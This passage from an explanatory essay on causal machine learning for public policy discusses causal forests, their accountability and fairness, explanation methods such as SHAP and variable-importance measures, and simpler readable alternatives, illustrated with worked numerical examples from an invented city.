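Rehill and Biddle also suggest, in what they call a side note, that usability and accountability can conflict. An official can act only on what she understands. If she reads only a simple summary of the forest, other people can understand her decision by reading the same summary. If better tools let her use the whole forest, those people may need to understand the whole forest too.

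Suppose the invented city has a second programme, with places for half its residents. The four groups are the same size as before, and the forest estimates every effect correctly.

| Group | Effect in the full model | Effect in the linear summary |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30, weak language | 300 | 200 |
| 30 or over, weak language | 100 | 200 |
| Under 30, good language | 100 | 200 |
| 30 or over, good language | 300 | 200 |

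One official reads only a best linear projection, a linear regression that summarises how the effect varies with chosen covariates. Here it gives both age and language a coefficient of zero. Being older raises the effect by 200 for good speakers and lowers it by 200 for weak ones, so these differences cancel out. She concludes that everyone gains about the same and holds a lottery. Another official studies the full model and gives the places to the two groups that gain 300.

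Someone who loses the lottery can get a complete explanation in one sentence. A good speaker under 30 whom the second official turns down needs a longer one, because being older helps good speakers but counts against weak ones. With two covariates, such an explanation is still manageable. With the 34 in the schooling study, an official might rely on a pattern that takes six conditions to describe, or on a general impression, formed from dozens of charts, that she can't describe.

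Rehill and Biddle are therefore right about explaining a decision. They also say that if an official relied only on the linear summary, the underlying model is essentially irrelevant for accountability. But she also has to justify the decision, and the summary isn't enough for that. The lottery gains an average of 200 per place, when the city could have gained 300. An auditor who saw only the summary couldn't find this out, or tell whether poor nuisance models had distorted the average of 200.

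The second official can make her decision easier to check by writing down the rule she used and the four estimates behind it. An auditor can then test that rule without understanding the rest of the forest. So better usability makes accountability harder mainly when officials don't record what they learned from the model.

### When a low estimate reveals a barrier

Many fairness methods for predictive models adjust the outputs to make them more equal across groups such as men and women. This can make sense when a low score means someone doesn't get a loan. Rehill and Biddle argue that adjusting a causal model's outputs in this way would usually defeat the model's purpose, because the analyst wants to find differences between groups.

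They imagine an Australian vaccination campaign that publishes material in English and several other languages and works for everyone except Vietnamese speakers. A low estimated effect for that group could lead the government to discover a bad translation. The real injustice would be for the analyst to adjust the model to show the same effect for every language group, because then nobody would know that there was anything to fix.

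The city's original training programme raises the earnings of weak speakers by 100 and those of good speakers by 300. An equalised model would estimate 200 for both. The overall average would still be correct, but no one would have a reason to ask whether weak speakers can follow the lessons.

An official might respond to the gap by adding language support. A rule that maximises the total gain would instead give every place to good speakers, so the estimate that could have exposed a barrier would be used to exclude people. Rehill and Biddle accept that fairness constraints are useful for rules of this kind. If the city reserved half of the places for weak speakers, the average gain per place would fall from 300 to 200. The forest can't be used to decide whether that is worth it, because that is a question about justice.

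People who would benefit less from a programme don't necessarily deserve it less, and they may benefit less because of another disadvantage. In a trial in Niger, very poor people benefited more from payments by mobile phone than from payments in cash. The trial covered only areas with a mobile signal. Rehill and Biddle point out that the phone payments would have helped less in remote places without one.

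The groups may also have received different treatments. Rehill and Biddle cite research on a training programme in which men were more likely to learn trades and women to train for lower-paid service jobs. A lower estimated effect for women could then come from the courses they took. Such differences in treatment violate the consistency assumption, and an analyst whose records list only "training" could not detect them.

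For models with indirect power, Rehill and Biddle propose a different standard of fairness, under which the model should give decision-makers the information they need to judge accurately what would be just. This covers errors and misleading results, but it relies on the decision-makers' values. An official who wanted to cut services for a minority could also use accurate estimates to do so. Rehill and Biddle reasonably leave such deliberate unfairness out of scope, since better modelling can't prevent it. But because officials could act this way, the people affected need access to the estimates too.

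### Who uses causal machine learning now?

In 2023, Rehill and Biddle wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet used causal machine learning in policy-making. They knew of one government project, in which the education directorate of the Australian Capital Territory worked with academics to study how pupils' wellbeing affects their later results. They also warned that governments often don't publish their analyses.

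Academic use is much easier to find. *How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?* (Rehill, 2025) reviews 133 peer-reviewed papers. The researchers generally used data sets with relatively few covariates. They dealt with confounding by adjusting for recorded covariates or, in some cases, by relying on experiments. In medicine, *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Pharmacoepidemiologic Studies* (Wang, Li and colleagues), based on a search for papers published up to December 2025, describes the use of causal forests in healthcare as increasing. But reviews of published papers can't show how often hospitals or ministries act on the results.

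Employment and Social Development Canada had already used the method before Rehill and Biddle posted their preprint. Its *Gender-Based Analysis Plus Exploratory Evaluation Study on Selected Labour Market Programs* (2023) applied a modified causal forest to training and wage subsidies. This variant chooses its splits partly to reduce selection bias, and combines individual estimates into effects for groups and for the whole population. The evaluators studied people who joined the programmes between 2010 and 2012 and followed them until 2018. Among participants in a programme for people with disabilities, women over 54 had the largest gains in earnings.

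The ministry thought such results could help it allocate resources, but there is little sign that they did so directly. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Horizontal Evaluation of the Labour Market Development Agreements* (2023) combined nine studies, including interviews, surveys and statistical work. An appendix gives individual and group effects for one training programme. The evaluation's two recommendations were to share lessons with the provinces and to keep improving the data, not to change who gets training. This looks like the indirect power that Rehill and Biddle expected, with the estimates far removed from any decision. Rehill and Biddle seem to have underestimated how much governments used these methods, but the Canadian reports don't show that a causal forest changed a policy.

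The ministry also has people who can challenge a model. According to the OECD, its internal evaluation team is well resourced, and outside experts review the team's methods and results. Michael Lechner, who designed the modified forest, advised Handouyahia and other ministry evaluators, who thank him in an earlier paper on the method, *Heterogeneous causal effects of labour market programs*. The 2023 study warned that participants and non-participants might have differed in ability, health or motivation, and that the method needs large data sets.

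Analysts can overlook such warnings as a method spreads. Employment and Social Development Canada's *A Practical Guide to Implement Modified Causal Forests* (February 2026), a set of workshop slides, teaches the method in ten steps on synthetic data about 13,628 unemployed people. The slides state that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding holds because the data include many personal characteristics and detailed work histories. But a dataset with 82 variables can still leave out a confounder such as motivation. Rehill and Biddle had warned that analysts might settle for a weak research design because it is easy to use many covariates, and that a biased study can be worse than none.

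Another conclusion in the slides is that the programme makes 17% of participants worse off, because their estimated effects are negative. If the estimates are noisy enough, some will be negative even when the programme helps everyone. An official who saw only the 17% figure might restrict a programme that harms nobody.

Another step is to test whether a difference between groups remains after balancing their other characteristics. In the synthetic data, non-Europeans gain 140 more than the average participant. After balancing, the difference falls to 63 and is no longer statistically significant. There is therefore no evidence of an effect of nationality, according to the slides. For women, the difference grows from 566 to 700 and remains significant.

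This is a useful check for an analyst who wants to know why effects differ, although a result of 63 doesn't establish that the true difference is zero. The check could mislead someone looking for barriers. If a minority gained less from a programme only because its members had less schooling, balancing would remove the gap from the results, but the minority would still gain less.

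## Can explanation methods show why an estimated effect varies?

The invented city's training programme raises the earnings of a good speaker under 30 by 300 a month, 100 more than the average gain of 200. Shapley values can divide that extra 100 between her age and her language skill. Learning that she is under 30 does not change the expected effect, because the programme works equally well in both age bands. Learning that she speaks well raises it by 100, whether we learn this before or after her age. Shapley values therefore assign +100 to language and 0 to age, although the same calculation assigned −250 to age when it explained her predicted earnings.

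An official who has to decide whom to train can use this result and ignore age. If she wants to improve the programme, she also needs to know why good speakers gain more, which she can't learn from the +100.

### An effect modifier need not be a cause

Suppose the programme's effect depends only on whether people finished school, which the city never recorded. The programme adds 400 a month for those who did and nothing for those who didn't. Three quarters of the good speakers finished school, but only a quarter of the weak speakers did. The average effects are then 300 for good speakers and 100 for weak speakers, as before, and language still receives +100. But if the city taught every weak speaker the language, the programme would still add only 100 a month to their earnings on average.

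Language is an effect modifier here, but it does not cause the difference in effect. Good speakers do gain more on average, whatever the reason, which is enough to guide the allocation of places but not to justify paying for language lessons.

Randomising who gets training would not show whether language skill causes the effect to vary, because language skill itself would not be randomised. Rehill and Biddle make this point about their schooling study, where even an experiment that varied the school-leaving age at random would show only a correlation between the gain from education and, say, a person's occupation. They call the problem "higher order selection effects". Local centring doesn't remove these effects, because it corrects for how people came to be treated, not for how they came to have their other characteristics. To learn whether language is a cause, the city would have to offer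 language lessons to a random half of the weak speakers and then see whether training helped that half more.

An attribution can seem to recommend an action that it doesn't support. Bo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *A pseudo-outcome-based framework to analyze treatment heterogeneity in survival data*, studied 1,903 young asthma patients in Pittsburgh, a quarter of whom had received a written plan for managing their asthma. They estimated how much the plan improved each patient's chance of avoiding another emergency visit for a year. Flu vaccination was among the covariates that mattered most for this effect according to Shapley values, and vaccinated patients seemed to benefit more. One of their conclusions was that promoting flu vaccination is important for reducing asthma attacks. There may be good medical reasons to promote it, but this result doesn't provide one, because families who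 vaccinate their children may simply be more likely to follow a written plan.

### Why the usual shortcut fails

Calculating Shapley values directly takes a long time, so analysts who use forests usually turn to TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm that works through the trees one by one and combines the results. This works for an ordinary forest because its prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, so its Shapley values are the averages of the trees' Shapley values. But a causal forest's estimate isn't an average of tree estimates, so, as Patinier and colleagues point out, analysts can't apply TreeSHAP to it directly.

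A forest of two trees shows the difference. In a resident's leaf of the first tree, the covariance of the two residuals is 50 and the variance of the treatment residuals is 0.25, which gives an effect of 200. In her leaf of the second tree, the covariance is 10 and the variance is 0.10, which gives an effect of 100. The average of the two effects is 150. If the treatment residuals average zero in both leaves, the causal forest instead divides the average covariance of 30 by the average variance of 0.175 and gets about 171. An explanation whose parts add up to 150 therefore doesn't explain the forest's estimate.

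Model-agnostic methods, such as the KernelSHAP that Bo and colleagues used, avoid this problem. Rehill and Biddle report that the maintainers of the grf package question whether SHAP suits causal forests, given how the forest uses its trees to weight people. Rehill and Biddle think the same doubt applies to any tool that ignores this weighting, which seems too broad. A causal forest returns one estimate for each set of covariates, and a model-agnostic method can describe how that estimate changes without using any information about how the forest produced it. The real drawback is the amount of computation, since the forest has to produce a great many additional estimates for each person.

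### What the schooling study found

Rehill and Biddle calculated SHAP values with the EconML package. To save time, they used a forest of 1,000 trees, so they explained a different forest from the 50,000-tree one they used for their main estimate.

Men gained more from an additional year of education than women did, and middle-aged people gained more than the young or the old. People whose parents had worked in high-status jobs also generally gained more. For one man born in 1963, the estimated gain was almost double the average. His age and sex raised the estimate, and having left home at 15 lowered it slightly.

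Even if the values are valid, Rehill and Biddle doubt that they help an official much. Each set explains one person's estimate, and someone faced with thousands of sets may miss the important pattern without knowing it. Rehill and Biddle see more promise in using SHAP to find faults. If the analyst wrongly included a covariate that education itself had changed, it might appear near the top of the list. If a covariate that should matter is not near the top, the data may contain an error.

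They also used the importance measure built into grf, which counts how often the trees split on each covariate and gives more weight to splits near the top. Date of birth scored 0.524, followed by sex (0.083), the country where people last went to school (0.071) and the status of their father's occupation (0.047).

These scores don't mean that age matters six times as much as sex. A tree can split on sex only once along any path, because everyone below that split has the same sex, but it can split on date of birth repeatedly. Patinier and colleagues likewise warn that split counts can favour covariates with many possible values. The counts also depend on how the survey records information. It codes the father's occupation in six ways, which together score 0.096, so the father's occupation as a whole outranks sex. Because the scores always add up to one, a forest would produce a ranking even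 if the effect were the same for everyone.

Rehill and Biddle call the measure naive and recommend it only as a starting point, for example to choose which covariates to plot. They find it almost useless for accountability, since a split on sex doesn't show whether the model's estimates of how the effect differs between men and women are misleading.

### How much variation would be lost without a covariate?

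A better measure starts from the variation in the effect itself. Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt (2023), in *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous causal effects*, define the importance of covariate j as the share of that variation which disappears when nobody knows j:

importance of j = (Var[τ(X)] − Var[E(τ(X) | X₋ⱼ)]) / Var[τ(X)]

X₋ⱼ stands for all the covariates except j. In the city, half the residents gain 100 and half gain 300, so the variance of the effect is 10,000. Someone who knows only a resident's age expects a gain of 200 for everyone. The variance of the expected gain is then zero, so language has an importance of 1. For someone who knows only language, the variance stays at 10,000, so age has an importance of 0.

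Hines and colleagues can measure how much a covariate explains the variation in an effect, even though nobody has ever observed an individual's effect. They compare the error of a model that uses the covariate with the error of one that doesn't. People's individual deviations from the CATE, which can't be learned from any data, add the same amount to both errors, so they cancel out.

They call this version leave-one-out. A keep-one-in version measures how much of the variation a covariate explains alone, and a Shapley version averages the covariate's contribution over all the sets of covariates it could join. The three results can differ sharply. The table shows them for the city's original programme and for its second one, which adds 300 for young weak speakers and older good speakers and 100 for everyone else. The last two rows show the results for the original programme in the second city,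 where 80% of older residents and 20% of younger ones speak well.

| Programme | Covariate | Leave-one-out | Keep-one-in | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original | Age | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Language | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | Age | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Original, in the second city | Language | 0.64 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Original, in the second city | Age | 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

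In the second programme, neither covariate is useful without the other, so keep-one-in misses both. In the second city, age gets credit under two of the three measures only because it is correlated with language, as it did in the SHAP explanation of earnings there. Hines and colleagues report the same pattern in an example with six covariates and a total variance of 8. A covariate that did not change the effect, but was correlated with one that did, scored 0 under leave-one-out, 0.25 under keep-one-in and 0.125 under Shapley.

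Leave-one-out has the opposite weakness. If an analyst drops one of the six codings of the father's occupation, the other five still contain nearly all of its information, so each coding would score close to zero. Hines and colleagues suggest dropping such covariates together.

*Variable importance for causal forests* adapts leave-one-out to the causal forest by training a second forest without the covariate being assessed. Dropping a confounder could bring confounding back, so the method still uses all the covariates to calculate the residuals and leaves one out only in the final forest. This is enough unless the confounder also modifies the effect. In that case, the second forest gives the wrong average because it puts more weight on people whose treatment was hard to predict.

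Suppose half of the weak speakers and a tenth of the good speakers take the original programme. The treatment residuals then have a variance of 0.25 among weak speakers and 0.09 among good ones. A forest that can't see language estimates

(0.25 × 100 + 0.09 × 300) / (0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 153

instead of 200. Calculated from the squared gaps between the full estimates and this one, the importance of language would be about 1.2, more than all the variation there is. The method therefore adds a correction, estimated from the original forest, which here would bring 153 back to 200.

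Rehill and Biddle could not use either approach because the existing software did not handle continuous treatments, such as years of education. Hines and colleagues have sketched an extension that would handle them.

### Is there any variation to explain?

A ranking of the variables that explain an effect's variation can look convincing even when the effect varies little. Hines and colleagues applied their measures to a randomised trial of HIV drugs, comparing 561 patients on one drug with 522 who also took a second. Adding the second drug raised the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, by about 28 per cubic millimetre on average. When they fitted the models and measured the variation on the same patients, the effect had a standard deviation of 56 to 60, and its variance was clearly above zero. When they used separate patients for the two steps, the standard deviation fell to about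 35, and the confidence interval for the variance included zero.

Almost every version of the analysis ranked the patient's initial CD4 count and homosexual activity as the top two covariates. Someone who saw only the rankings would have been reassured by their stability, without learning that the effect might hardly vary at all. Hines and colleagues recommend measuring the total variation before ranking covariates.

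Testing whether a single covariate matters is harder because, if its true importance is zero, the usual standard error is unreliable and the test becomes too cautious. Splitting the data gives a valid test but a less precise estimate of importance. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke, 2026) avoids this by testing whether the covariate matters for anyone. The method expresses the covariate's importance as a function of a person's covariates, then smooths that function by averaging over similar people. With suitable weights, the smoothed function is zero everywhere only if the original is, so testing one also tests the other. The method works for leave-one-out, keep-one-in and Shapley importance, and it provides confidence bands for the smoothed function.

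This fills a gap, but a significant result still needs careful reading. In the second city, the Shapley value of age for a good speaker under 30 is −30, because learning her age first lowers the expected effect from 200 to 140. With enough data, the test would correctly find that age has some Shapley importance, and a hasty reader might conclude that the programme works differently at different ages.

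Morzywołek and colleagues also aim to describe the population rather than a particular fitted model. That suits an official who wants to learn how a programme works. An auditor who wants to know which covariates a ministry's forest used needs a different method, because a covariate can matter in the population even if the forest did not use it.

### Separating main effects from interactions

CausalTreeHFD, which Patinier and colleagues published in October 2026, does explain a fitted forest. It writes the estimated effect as a sum:

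τ(x) = τ₀ + Σ τⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ τⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here τ₀ is the average effect, each τⱼ is the main effect of one covariate, and each τⱼₖ is an interaction between two. Many sets of terms could add up to the same estimate. The method uses the Hoeffding decomposition, which picks out one set by requiring every interaction to average zero among people who have the same value of either of its covariates. Each interaction then contains only what neither covariate can explain alone.

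For the city's original programme, the decomposition is 200 plus or minus 100 for language, with no other terms. For the second programme, both main effects are zero, and the variation of plus or minus 100 comes entirely from the interaction between age and language. Ordinary Shapley values would give a young weak speaker +50 for age and +50 for language, which hides that neither matters without the other.

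Patinier and colleagues get round the problem with TreeSHAP by changing the forest. They calculate an effect in each tree and average the results, which gives 150 instead of 171 in the two-tree example. They first prune leaves with too few people, by default fewer than 20, so that every tree has enough data for its own estimate. They prove that, under standard assumptions, both this additive forest and its decomposition approach the truth as the sample grows. They also tried keeping the original forest and training boosted trees to copy its estimates, then decomposing the copy.

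The tests used three kinds of simulated data with known true effects. In experiment A, the effect was 1 for people with positive values of two covariates and 0 for everyone else, and all the covariates were independent. In experiment B, the effect was half the product of two covariates, and all eight covariates were correlated. Experiment C was like B but with 20 covariates and 10,000 cases. The table reports R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a method that does no better than giving everyone the average.

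| Comparison | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalTreeHFD with the original forest | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Linear summary with the original forest | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Original forest with the true effect | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| CausalTreeHFD with the true effect | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Linear summary with the true effect | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The linear summary, a best linear projection, fails in B and C because each covariate raises the effect for some people and lowers it for others. A boosted-tree version and one that applied TreeSHAP to the additive forest both scored within 0.02 of CausalTreeHFD on every comparison.

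The methods differed when Patinier and colleagues compared the separate components. With correlated covariates, TreeSHAP partly mixed main effects into its interactions. The correlation between the two reached 0.25, compared with at most 0.08 for CausalTreeHFD. In C, CausalTreeHFD's interaction had an R² of 0.40 with the true one, compared with 0.35 for the other two methods. The advantage is modest, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether two covariates work separately or only together.

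### A faithful account of a poor estimate

For B, CausalTreeHFD reproduced the forest almost perfectly, but the forest explained only about 40% of the variation in the true effect. The forest's typical error was still 77% as large as the error from assigning everyone the average effect. An official reading an accurate chart of this forest would therefore be learning in large part about its mistakes.

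The variation in the effect was hard for the forest to estimate in B because it made up only about 1% of the variation in outcomes. That may not be unusual for a policy with small effects on something as noisy as earnings. In real data, an analyst can measure only the agreement with the forest, so if she saw 0.96 she would not know whether her situation was like A or B.

Attributions can pick out the right covariates even when the effect estimates are wrong. Bo and colleagues simulated patients and measured how much of the total Shapley value went to covariates that changed the treatment effect. Causal survival forests, a variant of causal forests for outcomes such as the time until the next emergency visit, did fairly well on this measure but gave badly biased estimates. In the most complex scenario, they predicted that the treatment would help every patient in around 40% of the simulations.

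Patinier and colleagues also analysed two real datasets. The first covers 1,566 American smokers, about a quarter of whom quit between 1971 and 1982. Quitting led to an estimated average weight gain of 3.3 kilograms. CausalTreeHFD attributed 51% of the variation in this effect to weight in 1971, 12% to years of smoking and 10% to height. Initial weight also ranked first by grf's split counts, but with a score of only 0.26. Patinier and colleagues say that this score clearly understates its influence, which is true if CausalTreeHFD's shares are right, but nobody knows the true effects in these data.

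CausalTreeHFD's agreement with the original forest was 0.88 here, lower than in any of the simulations. The linear summary's agreement was apparently only 0.31 (the paper labels that row "shap", which seems to be a mistake). An analyst could avoid most of the mismatch by using the additive forest for estimates as well as explanations, which would not have reduced accuracy in the simulations.

The second dataset comes from a survey experiment with 13,198 Americans. About half, chosen at random, were asked whether the country spends too much on "assistance to the poor", and the rest were asked the same question about "welfare". Only 11% said "too much" about assistance to the poor, compared with 48% about welfare. Political views accounted for 52% of the variation in this effect and party identification for 23%, and the effect was about 5 percentage points larger for conservatives than for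 liberals. CausalTreeHFD matched the forest almost exactly, and even the linear summary reached 0.81. Because the wording was assigned at random, the experiment shows that it changed people's answers. But conservatives differ from liberals in many other ways, so their political views may not be what made them more sensitive to the wording.

Smaller shares are harder to interpret. Hours worked and industry each accounted for about 3% of the variation in the survey experiment. In simulation C, the 18 covariates that had no influence on the effect also received a combined share of about 3%. CausalTreeHFD provides no standard errors or confidence intervals, so an analyst can't tell whether such a share is real. Patinier and colleagues warn that small datasets may produce spurious discoveries.

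When the treatment was randomly assigned, as in the survey experiment, she can at least check the estimates group by group before she explains them, as Athey and colleagues did in the student-aid trials. If the groups with the highest estimates don't respond more than the others, there is no point in asking which covariates produced the ranking.

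## Can a causal model be made simple enough to read?

CausalTreeHFD and similar methods keep the causal forest and describe it. An analyst can instead replace the forest with something an official can read in full, as Rudin recommends for predictive models. The replacement could be a single tree that estimates effects, a tree that approximates a forest, a linear regression, or a tree that only assigns people to treatment.

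### One tree of effects

A causal tree is a decision tree in which each leaf gives an estimated effect. In the simplest version, this is the average outcome of the treated people in the leaf minus that of the untreated. At each step, the algorithm picks the question with the highest heterogeneity score:

(n_L · n_R / n²) × (τ̂_L − τ̂_R)²

Here n_L and n_R are the numbers of people on the two sides of the split, n is their total, and τ̂_L and τ̂_R are the estimated effects on each side. A short causal tree is simulatable and shows how covariates combine. But single trees are unstable, and without random assignment the score can be highest for the wrong split.

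This happens in the invented city under the caseworkers' scheme, where mostly weak speakers go to training.

| First question | Estimated effects on the two sides | Heterogeneity score | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 100 (weak), 300 (good) | 10,000 | 122,500 |
| Age | −50 (under 30), −250 (30 or over) | 10,000 | 0 |

The two questions show the same amount of heterogeneity, although the programme works equally well at every age. The apparent age gap arises because older good speakers earn a lot and mostly stay out of the programme, which makes training look especially harmful for older residents. The standard causal forest avoids this through local centring.

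Ihlo and Behr (*Splitting the Difference*, 2026) solve the problem inside the tree with the bias score in the last column, which is the squared change in the average estimated effect when the data are split. The raw estimate for the whole city is −150. Splitting by language changes the average to 200, so its bias score is 350², or 122,500. Splitting by age leaves the average at −150, so its bias score is 0. Their method, IntCF (interpretable causal forest), picks the question with the highest score of either kind, so it starts with language. It then uses held-out data to work out how much each split contributed to finding variation and to removing bias, and language should get credit for both here.

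In simulations with 5 to 50 covariates and 500 to 5,000 training cases, IntCF's importance scores almost perfectly separated the covariates that changed the effect from the rest. Three other kinds of causal forest usually did worse, but Ihlo and Behr switched off the extra weight that grf's measure normally gives to splits near the top of a tree, which may have put that measure at a disadvantage. IntCF estimated individual effects more accurately than the grf type of forest on a benchmark with simulated outcomes for infants (an error of 2.99 compared with 3.67), but less accurately on another benchmark, ACIC 2016 (1.57 compared with 1.32).

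IntCF is a forest that averages many trees, so people can't read the model itself, but they can read its importance scores, which distinguish confounders from effect modifiers. The same algorithm can also grow a single readable tree, but these tests didn't measure how accurate that tree would be.

### Copying a forest into a tree

An analyst who already has a forest can distil it. Rehill (2024), in *Distilling Interpretable Causal Trees from Causal Forests*, does this in three steps:

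1. Train a causal forest and record its estimated effect for each person.
2. On half of the data, fit a short regression tree to those estimates instead of to the outcomes.
3. Use the other half to calculate a new effect for each leaf from doubly robust scores.

The tree is honest, like those in a causal forest, because it uses separate halves of the data. Rehill also tried an evolutionary algorithm for the second step. It starts with hundreds of random trees, changes or recombines them, and keeps each new version only if it scores better than its parent. Unlike the usual algorithm, it can revise early questions.

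He applied the method to an experiment with 419 Miami voters. Canvassers talked to some of them about transgender people and to the others about recycling, then measured attitudes towards transgender people on a scale from 0 to 100. The tree first divided voters by their initial attitudes. Among those with lower scores, registered Democrats showed a substantial effect. An official could understand this result quickly, but only about 210 people were left to estimate the effects in all the leaves.

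Rehill warns that many other trees may fit almost as well, and suggests looking at several. That would show which groups depend on chance, but comparing dozens of trees is almost as hard as reading a forest. A short tree also assigns everyone in a leaf the same effect, which hides any differences within the leaf.

### What simplification cost in the schooling study

Rehill and Biddle tested how much accuracy they would lose by shrinking their forest of 50,000 trees. All the versions used the same nuisance models. The full forest's R-loss, which measures how badly the estimated effects fit the residuals, was 3.52 billion. The table shows how much higher or lower the R-loss was for each of the other versions.

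| Model | Difference in R-loss (millions) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 trees | −0.03 |
| 1,000 trees | 2.5 |
| 100 trees | 10.4 |
| 10 trees | 100.4 |
| 1 tree | 111.2 |
| Distilled tree | 10.6 |

A rise of 111.2 million is only about 3%, but most of the 3.52 billion is noise in people's incomes, which no model of the effect could remove. The trees' errors can be roughly estimated by assuming that the forest is exactly right. The extra R-loss is then the average product of the squared treatment residual and the squared error in the estimated effect. If people's schooling typically differs from the treatment model's prediction by two years, the single tree would typically be wrong by about 5,300 dollars, nearly as much as the average gain of 5,753, and the distilled tree by about 1,600.

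Rehill and Biddle also compared the estimates directly. The single tree's estimates differed from the large forest's by over 50% on average, while the distilled tree again did about as well as 100 trees. They concluded that making the model interpretable increased the error unacceptably in this application.

They used the large forest as a stand-in for the true effects, which nobody knows. They reasoned that a causal forest approaches the truth as the sample grows, and that more trees make it more accurate. But adding trees removes only the error that comes from having too few of them. A forest of 50,000 trees can still be wrong because the sample is small, incomes are noisy or a confounder is missing.

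Suppose the true gain for some group is 5,000 dollars, the forest estimates 7,000 and a short tree estimates 6,000. The tree is closer to the truth, but a comparison with the forest would count the tree's estimate as 14% too low and the forest's as having no error.

### Why simulations were kinder to distilled trees

Rehill used simulated data from ACIC 2016, a competition for causal methods, so he could measure errors against the truth. He used ten designs with different patterns of effects and confounding, each with 4,802 cases and 58 covariates. He trained on half of the cases and tested on the other half. He then repeated the tests after adding noise and correlated covariates. No tree had more than four levels of questions, and the forest had 10,000 trees.

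| Type of tree | Designs in which it beat the forest, original data | Designs in which it beat the forest, noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled, evolutionary algorithm | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Distilled, usual algorithm | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| The forest's best tree by R-loss | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Single tree trained on the raw data | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

His claim that the distilled tree beats the forest in most simulations is therefore true only for the noisy data. On the original data, the evolutionary tree's average error was between 2% and 128% higher than the forest's. The evolutionary algorithm considered 800 trees in each of 400,000 generations, yet it did no better on the noisy data than the usual quick algorithm.

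The added covariates increased the forest's error more than the distilled tree's. In the last design, the forest's error rose from 2.31 to 4.19, while the evolutionary tree's rose from 2.81 to 3.22. Rehill suggests that each tree in a forest can use only a random selection of covariates, which may leave out the important ones when many are irrelevant. A distilled tree can use all of them, and the forest has already averaged away some of the noise in the values the tree is trained to predict. This explanation is plausible, but distillation sometimes increased the error even on noisy data. In one design, the forest's error was 0.23 and the evolutionary tree's was 0.74.

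The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The schooling study's worst figures, 111.2 million and 50%, are for an undistilled tree, and trees of that kind also did badly in the simulations. For the distilled tree, the papers differ mainly in how they evaluate it. The direct comparison measures agreement with the forest, so the tree could not have scored better than the forest itself.

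The distilled tree could in principle have scored better on the R-loss, but Rehill found that measure too noisy to rank the trees. In the noisy designs, the R-loss would have identified the more accurate of the forest and the evolutionary tree only six times out of ten. The schooling survey resembles those designs in at least one way, since it includes six overlapping codings of the father's occupation. The evidence against a single undistilled tree is strong, but it remains unknown whether the distilled tree was really worse than the forest.

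### A straight line through the effects

To make a best linear projection, the analyst calculates a doubly robust score for each person and fits a linear regression of these scores on a few covariates. Each coefficient shows how the estimated effect changes with its covariate when the others stay the same, and each has a standard error. The method doesn't need a forest, although the analyst can use one to choose the covariates.

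Rehill and Biddle used the five covariates with the highest importance scores. Women gained about 2,950 dollars less than men from an extra year of education, and people born in the Philippines gained about 7,250 more than the comparison group. The gain rose by 39 dollars for each point on a scale of the father's occupational status. The regression has 13 coefficients, so chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as this last one about one time in seven. Even so, these are clear hypotheses that other researchers could test.

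A linear projection missed the differences in the city's second programme because they depend on two covariates together. It can also miss differences that follow a curve in a single covariate. For example, if a programme adds 300 a month to the earnings of people aged 45 but nothing for those aged 25 or 65, and the three groups are equally large, a linear projection on age shows no difference between them.

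| Age | True effect | Linear projection |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 100 |
| 45 | 300 | 100 |
| 65 | 0 | 100 |

The slope is exactly zero because the rise and the fall cancel out. An official who saw only the coefficient would think age made no difference, even though the effect depends only on age. A tree with two questions would give all three effects correctly.

Something similar may have happened in the schooling study. The coefficient on date of birth implies that people born ten years later gain about 475 dollars less from each extra year of education, so the line shows the largest gains for the oldest people, whereas the SHAP values indicated that middle-aged people gained most. The line may therefore fit younger people but not older ones. Rehill and Biddle say that the projection can mislead analysts who rely on it alone to understand how the effect varies. Plotting the scores against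 age would reveal a curve like this one, but not a pattern that depends on two covariates together.

### A rule for whom to treat

A policy tree answers a narrower question. The algorithm searches for the short tree that maximises the total of

Γᵢ − c

over everyone the tree assigns to treatment. Γᵢ is person i's doubly robust score and c is the cost of treating one person. Each leaf contains only an instruction to treat or not to treat.

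If training costs the equivalent of 150 a month per person, the best policy tree for the city's original programme has one question and assigns training only to good speakers. At a cost of 50, the best tree has no questions and assigns training to everyone, although good speakers still gain three times as much as weak ones. The tree shows a difference in effects only where that difference changes the decision. A caseworker can apply the tree exactly, and a resident can check which leaf she is in, but an official looking for a barrier that weak speakers face might learn nothing from it.

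In *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, Chiu (2025) prefers rules of the form "(A and B) or C". The algorithm takes effects estimated by another model and searches for a rule that picks out a large group with a large effect. To balance the two, it multiplies a measure of the group's effect by the group's share of the population raised to the power α. In the city, an α of ½ would select good speakers, who gain 300, while an α of 2 would select everyone, with an average gain of 200. Trying several values of α gives the official a choice of rules, from small groups with large effects to large groups with smaller ones.

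Chiu argues that such rules can describe more groups than trees of limited depth. Two rules that share two conditions and differ in a third, such as "(A and B and C) or (A and B and D)", require a tree with four levels, and a tree that deep can have 16 leaves. This is a fair objection to limiting depth, but an analyst could limit the number of leaves instead. The tree for this example needs only four questions and five leaves, so it is barely harder to read than the two rules, which have six conditions in total.

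The rules also depend on the effects that the other model supplies. Chiu warns that the search can overfit, especially when it looks for small groups with very large effects, and recommends using separate data to estimate the effect in the chosen group.

### A readable effect beside an unreadable outcome

If nobody needs to understand the nuisance models, only the part that describes the effect has to be simple. Balci, van de Wiel and Hoogland (2026), in *B-SLIM*, build a model on this principle:

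outcome = μ(x) + u · τ(x) + noise

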